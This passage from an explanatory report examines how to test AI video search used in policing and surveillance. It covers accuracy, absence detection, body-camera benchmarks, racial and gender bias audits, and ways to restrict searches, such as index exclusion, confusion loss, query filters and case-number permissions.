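Ranking helps a lot in an archive search. If the 18 true matches have the highest scores, they fill most of the first page, and the officer never sees the rest. The tester should therefore count how many of the first 20 results are right and how many matches the search found in total. Counting people instead of crops also helps, because the 1,000 false results may show only 50 people, each of whom appears many times.

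Ranking cannot help with a standing query, and after a thousand false alerts in three hours somebody would raise the threshold. If that cut the false-match rate to 0.001% and recall to 50%, the system would detect ten of the twenty true matches, miss the other ten, and raise ten false alerts. A test result for an alert therefore means little unless the tester also reports the threshold used.

### When the person was never there

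All these calculations assume that the footage contains a match. Often it doesn't, because the suspect left by another street or the witness remembered the wrong colour. A plain similarity search returns a full page of its closest results even when nothing matches.

Robotics researchers seem to have measured this problem more carefully than the video search industry has, because a robot wastes a trip each time it goes to fetch something that isn't there. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) tested 100 queries in each of eight scanned apartments. About 30% of the queries named objects that weren't there. The paper compared several ways of choosing a result, including the following, most of which start from captions that a model wrote for each picture.

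| Method | Absent objects correctly reported as absent | Present objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Return the closest caption's picture | 0% | 67% |
| Let a language model choose from the five closest captions, or reject them all | 9% | 77% |
| Check the five closest pictures with SAM 3 | 93% | 64% |
| Give a language model the captions and SAM 3's scores | 78% | 78% |
| Check every picture with SAM 3 | 68% | 73% |

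The language model did badly without pictures because it inferred objects from context. If the query was dish soap and a caption mentioned a kitchen sink and a bottle of cleaner, it could reasonably infer that there was soap. These inferences helped it find objects that the captions had left out, but they also led it to report nearly every absent object it was asked to find as present. In a police search, the same reasoning might lead a model to infer a knife from a caption about two men arguing outside a bar.

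The checker correctly rejected fewer searches for absent objects when it checked every picture than when it checked only five, because each additional picture is another chance of a mistake. If a checker wrongly accepts one picture in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of at least one false match in 1,000 pictures. A camera network produces far more pictures than the apartments, which had at most 1,000 each, so searching one gives far more chances for error.

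SAM 3 also found fewer objects when the query was longer than a simple noun. Recall fell by 17 percentage points when it checked caption results for queries such as "backpack by the couch". Most police descriptions are of this kind. The experiment covered household objects, and the percentages would probably differ for people on a street, but the advantage of a visual check was large enough that it probably applies to them too.

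Some police tools already check possible matches against the footage. Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues built OmniEye with the police department in Rochester, New York (*OmniEye*, 2026). The system divides body-camera footage into 30-second windows and stores a model's description of each. When an officer asks a question, it finds candidate windows and has the model examine the footage again before it can cite them.

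A tester can use the same volunteers to check how the system responds when the person sought isn't in the archive. The tester runs a search that finds a volunteer in an orange raincoat, removes that volunteer's clips from the test archive, and runs the search again. A good system now returns nothing, or marks its results as weak. If it returns a stranger in an orange jacket with nearly the same score, officers need to know that they can't use the score to judge whether the person is there.

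A search can return the wrong person even if its visual check is perfect. If the attacker from the mosque steps ran away unseen and another man in a grey hooded top walked past a camera ten minutes later, the search would correctly return the other man. Precision and recall measure whether a result matches the query, so a detective still has to establish whether it shows the right person.

### Results on police body-camera video

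Body-worn cameras shake, point the wrong way and record at night, so their footage is a hard test. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Pennsylvania collected 185 hours of police video that was already public, from three states (California, Illinois and Texas) and Washington, DC. For clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, 33 students marked what officers did, including whether they ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. The team then tested 12 models. The best were right about one-minute clips roughly 77% of the time and the worst 11%, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, published in September 2026.

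*EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) adds that even Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with high-risk actions such as "Weapon Out". An average of 77% can therefore hide much worse results on the events that matter most. Jihoon Chung, one of the researchers, told Princeton Engineering that even 95% would not be good enough for real use, but that depends on the use. A system with a 5% error rate would be unacceptable for reporting whether an officer drew a gun, but it might be very useful for choosing which of 10,000 unwatched recordings a supervisor should watch first.

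The article also says that current models have not substantially improved at this task. The study offers only limited support for this claim, because the models it names, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers tested none of the specialised products that police departments buy.

Mustafa and Husain tested newer models on 27 published recordings from 16 UK police forces, 118 minutes in all. Each model listed the events it found, with start and end times, choosing from 16 types such as handcuffing or Taser use. An event counted as correct if it had the right type and its times overlapped enough with those human annotators had marked. The main score, F1, combines precision and recall and reaches 100 only if both are perfect.

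| System | F1 for events | Reported events that the recording does not support |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own combination of models | 63.1 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% |

Even with one of the strongest models of early 2026, about one in seven reported events had no support in the recording. All four systems did worst on recordings full of shouting or crowd noise, where F1 ranged from 37.8 to 49.7. A police force planning to use such a tool to review protests would learn little from its average score.

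The set is small, and news outlets published 24 of the 27 recordings, so it contains more violence and more editing than footage from a normal shift. The models may also have seen some of the footage in training. An AI judge decided which events the recordings supported, but it agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 events in a separate check, so the figures are probably about right for this footage. The list had only 16 entries, and nobody has published comparable results for whatever an officer might type, so a buyer still needs a local sample.

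### Small models on fixed cameras

A company that analyses hundreds of cameras around the clock may not be able to afford the largest models. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that run on a single gaming graphics card, each with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The test used 950 videos from UCF-Crime, a public collection of mostly surveillance footage sorted into 13 kinds of incident, such as fighting and shoplifting. The system took one frame a second and asked the model whether the frame showed that kind of incident.

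The researchers checked 5,909 frames from 65 of the videos by hand to see how often the answers were right. They also ran all 13 questions on 50 ordinary videos in which none of these incidents happened.

| Model | Frames showing the incident that it flagged | Other frames that it flagged | Questions about ordinary videos that led to a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 1.5% |
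| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 39% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 62% |

InstructBLIP detected almost every incident, but only because it answered yes to most questions. An operator who asked all 13 questions about an ordinary video would get false alerts on about eight of them. Qwen2.5-VL would give a false alert on only about one in five ordinary videos, but it missed three quarters of the frames that showed an incident.

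Missing a frame matters less than missing an event, since a fight lasts many seconds and one alert is enough. Qwen2.5-VL did better when measured by event, flagging at least one frame in 67% of the crime videos. But the share was 87% for fights and only 23% for shootings. A shop that read only the average might rely on the system to detect shootings, which it detects worst.

Qwen2.5-VL flagged 0.07% of frames in ordinary footage. At that rate, a camera running day and night at one frame a second (86,400 frames a day) would produce about 60 false flags a day for a single question, and a hundred cameras would produce about 6,000. The study's videos are short and may not resemble any particular street, but the calculation shows why a tester has to run an alert on days of uneventful local footage.

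Wording had a large effect on the results. The researchers asked each question in three ways, from "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" to more roundabout versions. When asked whether the frame showed something that could be interpreted as an instance of the incident, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" for 80% of the hand-checked frames, and the share of real incidents it flagged dropped to 17%. Testers should therefore run each sampled query in two or three wordings and record how much the results change.

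Cavasin and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-VL cut review time by 85%. This figure compares the model's processing time with the length of the video. It doesn't include the time a person spends checking alerts, which would be the main cost for most buyers.

All four models were released between 2023 and early 2025, and similar models released since are probably better. The four models also processed one frame at a time, which makes it hard to tell a punch from a wave.

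### Telling loading from unloading

A witness to a burglary may say that two men were loading boxes into a van. If the system confuses loading with unloading, the officer searching for them could get footage of a delivery. *SOVABench* (Rabasseda, Nasrollahi and colleagues, 2026) uses surveillance footage collected by other researchers to test systems on similar pairs of opposite actions, including entering and leaving a vehicle, opening and closing a boot, and turning left and right.

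In the main test, the models received an example clip and had to rank 9,882 others by how well they matched it. Opposite actions counted as the same, so loading could match unloading. The best system used a freely available model, MiniCPM-V 4.5, to describe each clip in words and then compared the descriptions. It reached a mean average precision of 38.3, compared with 3.4 for random ranking. The models had clearly learned something about the actions, but a user would still have to look through many wrong clips.

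The researchers then tested whether models could tell the two actions in each pair apart. Random ranking scores 50.3, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.9. For practical purposes, the systems could not distinguish loading from unloading, which people find easy. The researchers also read the descriptions and found that models sometimes invented actions, left out the movement, or recognised the action but got its direction backwards.

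Increasing model size did not solve the problem, as Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, scored 29.1 in the main test, behind much smaller models. Sampling more frames per second made almost no difference. But these models are also from 2025 or earlier, and users of a commercial product would type a description instead of supplying a clip. A tester can check a newer product in an afternoon by filming a colleague putting ten boxes into a van and taking them out, then searching for each action.

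### Why equal accuracy does not rule out bias

A conventional bias audit compares error rates between groups. If a detector finds 95% of white pedestrians and 85% of Black pedestrians, the auditor can see the problem and the developer can work on it. The comparison requires knowing the right answer for every picture, which is easy when the question is whether it shows a pedestrian.

No label on the footage could give a correct answer for the query "suspicious person", because "suspicious" describes what an observer thinks. The system will still return somebody, so an auditor can measure whom it picks.

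A search can also have equal recall for two groups of people but return more false matches for one of them, even when the description is ordinary. Suppose the million crops from the earlier example show the two groups equally often, and recall is 90% for both. If the false-match rate is 0.1% for the first group and 0.2% for the second, the search wrongly returns 500 crops of the first group and 1,000 of the second. Innocent people in the second group would then receive twice as much police attention, and a table of recall figures would not show the difference.

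Researchers found this kind of problem in VLMs early on. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2021 audit in which CLIP assigned Black faces to non-human categories and men to categories related to crime. The auditors had supplied the labels CLIP chose from. Nobody had trained it to detect criminals, and a detector without a category for criminals could not have made the same mistake.

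Azizi and colleagues looked for similar effects in SteerViT, a research model that marks the part of a picture that matches a typed phrase. They arranged four people in a square and typed phrases that gave no visual reason to prefer any one. In many of the squares, the people were computer-generated and differed only in apparent race. The researchers moved each person through all four positions so a preference for one corner could not distort the result.

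When the square showed two men and two women, the model picked a man for "the person" about 85% of the time. For "the suspicious person", it picked the Black person 33 percentage points more often than for "the person". It also picked Black people 9.2 points more often for words such as "criminal" and "thief" than for the names of occupations, though the size of that difference is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 17.2 points). The researchers found the same pattern in 1,026 real photographs of groups, where the difference was smaller, at 2.6 points, but measured much more precisely.

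An ordinary accuracy audit would probably have passed this model. When given one picture at a time, it recognised gender correctly for 94% to 99% of people of every race. Yet when researchers gave it pictures of four women and typed "the man", it chose the Black woman 76% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Searching the training data for offensive captions would not have exposed the association with crime either, because the data never contained the words "criminal" and "thief".

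The same researchers tested four other models, and none of them linked crime words to Black people.

| Model | Extra selection of the Black person for crime words, compared with occupations |
|---|---|
| SteerViT | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.6 points |
| SAM 3 | 0.0 points |
| CLIPSeg | −0.1 points |
| Grounding DINO | −1.0 points |

This is reassuring for buyers of products based on those four, but it doesn't show that they are unbiased in general. SAM 3, Qwen2.5-VL and CLIPSeg showed stronger gender stereotypes about occupations than SteerViT did. SAM 3's results also depended on the pictures, which an auditor using only one set would have missed. Given four women and the phrase "the man", it chose the Black woman 43% of the time with computer-generated people but 22% with real faces, slightly below the 25% expected by chance.

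Additional training reduced SteerViT's association between race and crime from 9.2 points to 1.4. The model now applies the word "criminal" more fairly, but the result is still not meaningful, so blocking such words may be better than improving how the model handles them.

### Keeping the scene and changing the person

When real photographs of different people are compared, a model that rates the men in one set as richer may be reacting to their suits or offices. A paired test avoids this problem by keeping everything in the picture the same except the person.

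In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations, including doctors, cooks and lawyers. They used an image editor to change only the face, producing ten versions of each photograph that covered five racial groups and two genders. Clothes, background, pose and light stayed the same. They then showed five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two versions of the same photograph and asked which person appeared to earn more, which seemed better educated, and which they would feel more comfortable approaching.

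The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as the safer people to approach. In the income comparisons, they often chose white men and seldom chose Black women. The direction of the bias changed with the question, so no single bias score could describe a model, and a tester has to use the words that people will search for.

Each pair appeared twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers kept it only if the model chose the same person both times. They discarded 19% of comparisons, mostly because the model refused to answer. The results therefore cover only cases in which a model gave an answer. A search system built on the same model might not refuse, because it can rank people by a similarity score without prompting the model to choose between them.

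These were clear photographs of professionals, whereas a person on a street camera may have a face only a few pixels wide. At that size, skin colour, clothes and build probably matter more than facial features. A town can adapt the method to its own cameras by replacing the edited photographs with volunteers:

1. Choose queries from the log, such as "person loitering" and "person trying car doors", and add a few loaded ones, such as "suspicious person".
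2. Recruit volunteers of similar height and build from the groups to be compared, and let them describe their own race, sex and age.
3. Have two volunteers put on the same coat in turn and do the same thing at the same spot, a few minutes apart.
4. Run each query on both clips and record which one scores higher, and whether either would appear on the first page or set off an alert.
5. Repeat with other volunteers, cameras, clothes and times of day, and swap who goes first.

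If the system treats both groups alike, each should score higher in about half the pairs. Suppose the tester films 100 pairs and volunteers from one group score higher in 65 of them. Chance would produce a difference at least that large in fewer than one in 200 such tests, so it deserves an explanation. A result of 55 to 45 could easily be luck. To detect a true 55% preference reliably, the tester would need nearly 800 pairs. Most towns can't film that many, but a vendor could, as could several towns sharing the work.

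The size of the difference matters as well as how often it occurs. A 0.01 gap in similarity scores may have no effect on a search that returns only strong matches, but it can affect who sets off an alert if many people score close to the threshold. So the tester should also count how many volunteers from each group crossed the threshold while doing something harmless, such as waiting for a bus.

Few published tests of police video would reveal such a difference. Mustafa and Husain did not record anyone's race, age or gender, partly to protect privacy, and they warn that the lack of a disparity in their results is not evidence that none exists. Testing with volunteers who agree to take part and report their own race, age and gender avoids that difficulty, because nobody has to guess a stranger's race from a video.

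## Restricting what can be searched for

Testing measures how often a search fails, but some searches do the most harm when they succeed. The small town's risk assessment bans searches for people leaving the mosque. The search box still accepts those words, and a more accurate system would find the worshippers more reliably. To enforce the ban, the town has to restrict the system at some point between the cameras and the results page.

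The town or its vendor can restrict searches by keeping some things out of the index, training the model to be bad at certain matches, refusing some typed queries, or limiting what each account may do.

| Where the limit is | What it stops | What it costs | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index: no entries for people | Searches of stored video for a person, however the user words them | Searches for suspects and lost children | Whoever controls the indexing, by making a new index from video that still exists |
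| Model: training that gives pictures of the same person different embeddings | Following one person from picture to picture | Some accuracy in finding objects | The vendor, by installing another model |
| Typed query: a filter | Searches that the filter recognises as forbidden | Legitimate searches that resemble them | Usually the vendor, sometimes a local administrator |
| Permissions: rules for each account | Searches by the wrong people, on the wrong cameras or without a case number | Time and paperwork | A local administrator, and sometimes the vendor |

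Undoing a limit in the index or the model takes computing time or a new model, while filters and permissions are only settings.

### Keeping people out of the index

A system that searches an index can return only what is in the index. If the indexing software detects people and leaves them out, the query "person in a grey hooded top" has nothing to match, and neither does any other description of a person, in any language, including those nobody thought to forbid.

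The town would lose the ability to search for the man who attacked the worshipper, or for lost children. But it could wait to index people until a case requires it. At the speed Liu and colleagues measured for LOVO, with one frame indexed per second of video, eight graphics cards would need about four days to index a week of video from all 55 cameras. An hour of video from each of the ten cameras nearest the mosque would take about six minutes. A supervisor could approve that small index after an attack and have it deleted when the case closes.

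Software from Axis, a Swedish camera maker, can already work in a similar way. According to Axis' *Free-text search* (2026), the software makes embeddings when somebody searches, unless the operator turns on background processing, which makes them all the time. Axis recommends background processing for important cameras because it makes searches much faster. The software saves the embeddings either way, so the town would still need a rule for deleting them.

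This limit has gaps that depend on how the system works. An index of whole frames, or of every patch in a frame, includes people even if the system never isolates them as objects. Live alerts don't need an index, so the software would have to discard pictures of people before comparing the video with any standing query. As long as the town keeps the video, somebody can index it again.

### Person re-identification without training on people

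A vendor might try to limit the model instead by training it only on objects. *Emergent AI Surveillance* (Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo, 2025) found that this does not prevent person re-identification.

The researchers studied instance search, in which a user supplies a picture of one particular thing, such as a car, and the system looks for that same car in other pictures. From YouTube-VIS, a collection of short videos with the objects outlined and labelled, they made two training sets of about 93,000 pictures each, one with 1,792 different people and one with no people. They trained models on each set to give similar embeddings to pictures of the same object and different embeddings to pictures of different objects. They then tested how well the models could find other pictures of people who were not in the training sets.

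The results were scored by mean average precision. Suppose the collection holds three other pictures of a woman, and the system ranks them first, second and fifth. At each correct picture, the tester calculates the share of results so far that are correct, which gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5. The average of these is about 87%. The tester does this for every search and takes the mean of the averages.

Leaving people out of the training set made little difference to scores on YouTube-VIS. EVA-02, the best model trained on the set without people, scored 87.2%, compared with 89.7% when people were included. The results were similar for the three other models, including CLIP, which scored 86.8% without people and 88.7% with them.

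These models had already learned from other pictures before the experiment. CLIP's 400 million captioned pictures must have included a great many people, so its 86.8% doesn't show what a model can do if it has never seen a person. The best evidence for the paper's claim is that a copy of CLIP trained from scratch on the set without people still scored 78.4%. The pre-trained CLIP scored 68.3% before the extra training, so practice at telling objects apart made it much better at telling people apart.

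Researchers call it overlearning when a model acquires abilities beyond the task it was trained for. To tell one red car from another, for example, a model has to detect small differences in colour, shape and pattern, and the same kinds of differences distinguish people and their clothes.

Scores were much lower on pictures like those from surveillance cameras. The best model without people in its training set reached 34.6% on CUHK03 and 25.8% on Market-1501, two standard collections for testing re-identification. YouTube-VIS is probably easier because the pictures of each person come from the same short clip, so clothes and lighting hardly change. But a score of 34.6% is high enough to help someone follow a stranger. If there were only one other picture of the person, a score of 33% would mean that it came third in the search results.

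The finding also gives buyers a reason to read vendors' assurances about embeddings carefully. Axis says its embeddings are abstract representations that hold no readable information about hair or clothes and "can only be used for comparisons with other feature vectors". That may be accurate, but re-identification requires only such comparisons.

### Index exclusion and confusion loss

Nguyen and colleagues then tested two ways to remove the ability. One was index exclusion, which leaves people out of the index. They labelled the objects in each frame with Grounding DINO, the open-vocabulary detector, and left out the embedding of anything labelled "person". Labelling errors can therefore leave people in the index or remove objects that aren't people.

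Confusion loss changes the model. It adds a penalty during training whenever two pictures of people have embeddings that are too similar:

L = L(search) + λ × L(confusion)

L(confusion) = (1/γ) × log [ 1 + Σ exp(γ(s(i,j) − m)) ]

L(search) is the ordinary loss, which rewards the model for matching objects correctly, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum runs over pairs of pictures of people whose similarity s(i,j) is above a margin m. A larger γ makes training concentrate on the most similar pairs. With γ = 10 and m = 0.5, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 adds about 55 to the sum, and a pair at 0.6 less than 3. Two pictures of the same person tend to be very similar, so training pushes them apart especially hard.

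The model needs pictures of people to learn this. A police force that chose a model trained only on objects to avoid using personal data would have to use personal data after all to apply confusion loss.

The table gives the results for CLIP, as mean average precision in per cent. OVIS is a collection of videos in which objects partly hide one another.

| Collection and what the search looks for | No safeguard | Index exclusion | Confusion loss | Both |
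|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VIS, people | 86.8 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 1.7 |
| YouTube-VIS, other objects | 89.9 | 89.0 | 82.8 | 82.0 |
| OVIS, people | 66.9 | 0.8 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| OVIS, other objects | 63.5 | 63.0 | 51.9 | 51.5 |
| CUHK03, people outlined by hand | 33.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| CUHK03, people found by a detector | 32.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Market-1501, people | 23.5 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

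With both safeguards, re-identification scores fell below 2% on every collection. If there were only one other picture of a person, a score of 2% would mean that it ranked 50th.

The combination reduced accuracy for other objects by 7.9 percentage points on YouTube-VIS and 12 points on OVIS. The paper's abstract describes this as "maintaining 82% of retrieval performance", but 82% is the resulting accuracy on YouTube-VIS. The model kept 91% of its original score there and 81% on OVIS.

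Confusion loss caused nearly all of that drop in scores for other objects. Index exclusion alone lowered them by less than one point and still removed most of the re-identification. Confusion loss is mainly useful as a backup when the detector mislabels people, and a buyer who needs accurate object search might reasonably do without it.

The figures for index exclusion are probably optimistic, because the researchers indexed objects using perfect outlines, and a real system has to draw its own. They also searched with pictures rather than typed words. Index exclusion should work against both, because it leaves nothing in the index to compare with the query, but the experiment does not show whether confusion loss would make it harder to find someone by typing "person in a red coat". Nguyen and colleagues also found that users can partly defeat these safeguards.

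### Who gets less protection

Index exclusion protects people only if the detector recognises them as people. Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that detectors' accuracy varies with skin tone, age and gender, as well as with conditions such as light. Suppose a detector fails to recognise the people in 1% of the pictures of one group and 3% of the pictures of another. With 100,000 pictures of each group, 1,000 of the first and 3,000 of the second would stay in the index, where a search could find them by accident.

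The researchers also ask whether religious or cultural clothing that is rare in the training pictures would weaken the protection. They had no figures for either problem because nobody had measured these differences on realistic surveillance footage. A town can get a rough answer by checking how many clips of each volunteer from its bias test remain in an index that should contain no people.

### What the law calls a match

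The legal status of re-identification was already unclear, and a model that learns it by accident raises further questions. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that, under the EU's directive on police data, a police force using such a model on video of people is processing personal data, even if the developer trained the model only on objects. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, takes a similar view of models from which users can obtain personal data that the developers never meant to provide.

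The directive also restricts decisions that rely only on automated processing and seriously affect someone. The researchers think instance search would usually fall outside this rule because detectives check the results against other evidence before they act. However, two or three sightings near a crime scene might be enough to make someone a suspect.

They also doubt that the matches count as biometric identification, because build, clothes and bags don't uniquely identify anyone, and it is often impossible to tell which of these features a model used. A legal definition that covered all of them would make any AI search for a person's appearance biometric identification, while one that covered none would let a system follow someone around a city without triggering the strictest rules.

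The gap may be narrower than they suggest, because the final AI Act also lists profiling during police investigations as high-risk, whether or not it uses biometric data. The paper leaves open how accurate an accidental ability has to be before the law treats the system as an identification system. It also leaves open how an organisation can limit its purposes if it discovers new abilities after installation, and what it must do to an embedding so that it no longer identifies anyone. The researchers want standards for testing and certification, with checks before a product goes on sale and while it is in use.

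### Flock's rules for typed searches

Most vendors restrict the typed query instead, which is cheaper and still allows searches for people. Flock's rules for FreeForm are among the best documented. As Thomas described them in April 2026, searches for racial or antisemitic slurs, sexual innuendo, people's names or other personal information return no results. A search that might touch on First Amendment rights (the US Constitution's protection of speech, religion and assembly) triggers a warning. If the officer goes ahead, the search goes to a superior for review.

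Thomas also reports a demonstration in Dunwoody, Georgia, in which a Flock employee searched for "Star of David" and "cowboy hat". The software blocked the first search and allowed the second. This shows that the filter can recognise a well-known religious symbol, but two searches are far too few to estimate how often it fails.

The description is inconsistent about what happens to such searches. Under the rule on protected expression, an officer can read the warning and continue. Later, Thomas writes that the software should "recognize, flag, and block" searches for stickers that show religion or nationality, and that "Star of David" and "Japanese flag" should return nothing. Perhaps Flock blocks religious and national symbols and only warns about political ones, but the published rules don't make that distinction. A buyer should ask for a list of categories with the outcome for each, then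 test the software against it.

Some logged searches show what the filter did in practice. HaveIBeenFlocked, a website critical of the company, publishes search logs obtained from police departments. Its *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* examines 606 searches of Dunwoody's network between August and December 2025 by an account called "Flock Intelligence". Even if some were tests of the filter, which the site considers unlikely, the responses still show how the filter handled them.

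| Typed search | Response |
|---|---|
| "vehicle with trump bumper sticker" | Warning, but the search ran |
| "don't tread on me flag" | Warning, but the search ran |
| "german shepard in back of pickup truck" | Warning |
| "vehicle with a Falcons logo" | Allowed |
| "yellow backpack", as a search for people | Allowed |
| "car with two occupants" | Blocked |
| "crazy looking car" | Blocked |

The site criticizes Flock for blocking "crazy looking car" while letting an officer search for supporters of a particular politician. This criticism of Flock's priorities is fair, but some of the blocks have an explanation. Flock doesn't allow searches for people on plate readers, which may be why the filter blocked a search for the number of people in a car. The warning about the dog looks like a mistake, probably caused by the word "german".

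The rules may have changed since then. TechRadar reported in September 2026 that Flock blocks some terms related to race, ethnicity and religion. 404 Media found police searches that mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. These searches don't show that the filter failed, because it isn't clear which rules applied when officers ran them.

Even a perfect filter would leave the index unchanged. In *Flock Dodges Dunwoody Question with Demo Defense*, van Pelt points out that the company built the filter and can change it at any time without telling anyone. Anyone who could search without the filter could search the same index, including all the footage from before the filter was changed.

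### Why a list of words cannot cover meanings

A simple filter checks the typed words against a list, but the search works by meaning, so blocking an idea would require a list of every way to describe it. Each supported language adds more phrases to that list. Axis accepts queries only in English. Vivotek's *Overview of AI Hub*, a help page from another camera maker, names dozens of supported languages but gives examples of forbidden words only in English.

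Vendors therefore often add a language model that checks the whole sentence. Axis uses one alongside its list, which covers slurs, nationalities, political and religious beliefs, religious clothing, emotions, sexual orientation, and negative judgements such as "criminal". Blocking negative judgements makes sense given the bias tests described earlier. A model handles new phrasings better than a list does, but it also makes mistakes.

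Filters can also be inconsistent over time. Greene et al. (2025) tested the filters on several AI image generators weekly and found that almost no prompt was blocked every week, and that different companies rarely blocked the same prompt in the same period. Video search filters may be more consistent, but a buyer can find out only by running the same test searches every month or so.

A better language model still can't recognise a sensitive search if the wording contains nothing sensitive. Suppose a warehouse has 200 workers, 50 of whom belong to a union. The union gives its members green rain jackets. Thirty members wear theirs to work, and five non-members wear similar ones. A search for "person in a green jacket" finds 35 people, 30 of whom (86%) are union members.

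The filter cannot detect that a search for green jackets will find union members, because the link between jackets and membership exists only in that warehouse. Blocking all searches for green jackets wouldn't make sense either, since a manager might need to find a thief who wore one. A filter can block the search term "union member", but preventing managers from using jackets to find members requires a rule about the purposes of searches and someone who checks whether managers follow it.

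### What strict filters do to witness descriptions

Filters can block words that witnesses use to describe suspects. Vivotek's list of offensive adjectives includes "fat", "skinny", "overweight", "underweight" and "dirty". The company says it bars them when they are offensive, so its software may let some through. But if a shopkeeper says that the robber was a skinny man in a dirty white coat, an officer may have to leave "skinny" and "dirty" out of the search, though they are two of the most useful details.

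This affects some people more than others. A filter meant to protect religious minorities can make them harder to find when they need help. Axis blocks searches for religious clothing, which presumably includes turbans. If an elderly Sikh man with dementia goes missing, his family will probably mention his turban first, but the police couldn't search for it, although they could search for "man in a flat cap".

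Race is the hardest subject to set a rule for. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Data update* (2026) quotes a Dunwoody police search for "light skin male with black hoodie and red shoes", which could easily be a witness's own words. A policy on one of Flock Safety's transparency pages forbids use "based solely on a protected class", such as race, sex or religion. That would allow the Dunwoody search, because it also mentions clothes. Verkada, another vendor, bars terms for race, ethnicity and nationality altogether, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verkada AI-powered search*.

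Verkada's rule is easier to enforce, and it probably hinders investigations less than it seems to. The software only has to leave skin colour out of its ranking, so an officer can still search for the black hoodie and red shoes and then compare the results with the witness's full description, including skin colour. The rule is a bigger hindrance when the witness noticed little else, but a search that included skin colour would then mostly return people who have nothing to do with the crime.

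A stricter filter blocks more of both kinds of search, and legitimate searches are far more common. In the log from the testing example, 50 of 10,000 searches looked for sensitive traits. Suppose a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest:

- Sensitive searches blocked: 50 × 0.9 = 45
- Other searches blocked: 9,950 × 0.02 = 199

About four in five blocked searches would be legitimate, so officers would learn to treat a refusal as a software fault, even when the refusal is justified. It helps if the refusal message names the rule and suggests a permitted search. Axis also lets users report words they think it should not block.

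### A menu of permitted searches

With an allowed list, the system refuses any search that isn't on the list. France did this with its eight events. A town that wants to search for people could give officers a form with 12 colours, 30 garments and 20 carried objects to combine into searches such as "person in a grey hooded top with a rucksack".

Limiting searches to a form restores much of what the fixed list of categories used to provide. The form has 62 entries and 7,200 combinations of one colour, one garment and one object. A tester can check every entry, a councillor can read them all, and somebody has to decide openly to add "turban" or "union badge". The model behind the form can still search for anything, so the vendor must ensure that the server accepts only searches from the form.

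Some products include both free-text search and fixed filters. Axis, for example, has filters for clothing colour, vehicle type and similar details, and says they give high-precision results but can't find types of object that nobody defined in advance. Vivotek also has fixed filters. A cautious buyer could turn off free text and keep the filters, if the product allows it.

With the form, officers can no longer search for whatever a witness noticed, such as a limp, a tattoo or a child seat on a yellow bicycle. If the town made a similar form for objects, and the two forms together covered 90% of the 7,000 object searches in the log and 70% of the 2,200 searches for a described person, 1,360 ordinary searches a year would not fit. That is nearly four a day, compared with the 199 a year that the filter wrongly blocked. But none of the 50 searches for sensitive traits could run in the words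 that officers typed.

The form doesn't solve the problem of the green jackets, because a colour and a garment can still be a proxy for something else, as can a place and time. "Person in a coat" is on the form, but if an officer searches for it on the camera opposite the mosque at half past one on a Friday, the results will show worshippers. The form therefore also has to limit cameras and hours, for instance by excluding cameras that face a place of worship, a clinic or a union office unless a supervisor adds them for one case.

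For the town, it seems best to combine the two. Officers would use the form for routine searches and ask a supervisor to approve free text for the rest, which would still go through a filter. If officers keep requesting the same search, such as "electric scooter", the town can test it and add it to the form. A large detective unit would probably find this too slow, but a shop that only investigates thefts might never need the free-text box.

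### Case numbers, sharing and other permissions

Permissions control who can search, on which cameras and for what stated reason, but they don't restrict the description a user enters. Flock is making several of them compulsory. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, report that by 1 January 2027 police will have to enter a code from their records system that ties each search to a case. Officers can override this in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review. It will also lock out users whose searches look abnormal until their department has investigated.

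Making the code compulsory should make a large difference, because few officers entered one when it was optional. According to HaveIBeenFlocked, 1.3% of Dunwoody's own searches had a case number in January 2025, and still only 19.9% did in December. A reviewer can use a real case number to compare the search with the case file, although having a number doesn't prove that the search was necessary.

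Customers will also be able to choose the types of offence for which outside agencies may search their data. A city could allow searches about homicide and refuse those about immigration. Flock already had a filter for this purpose. According to Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025), if an officer gives immigration enforcement or reproductive care as the reason for a search, the search excludes every network with the filter on. Local administrators can turn the filter on, and Flock applies it automatically in states whose laws clearly forbid such searches.

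All of these controls depend on the reason the officer gives. ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* argues that neither the original box for typing a reason nor the menu that replaced it established what officers were really doing. The new controls will have the same weakness unless the server checks the code against the department's records and takes the offence type from the case file.

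A restriction on one text field may not apply to another. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found hundreds of number-plate searches from June 2024 to October 2025 that included slurs or other terms for Romani people, many without any mention of a suspected crime. FreeForm's ban on slurs covers descriptions of what the cameras recorded, but the plate searches had a separate field for the reason for the search. A buyer therefore needs to test every field that accepts text.

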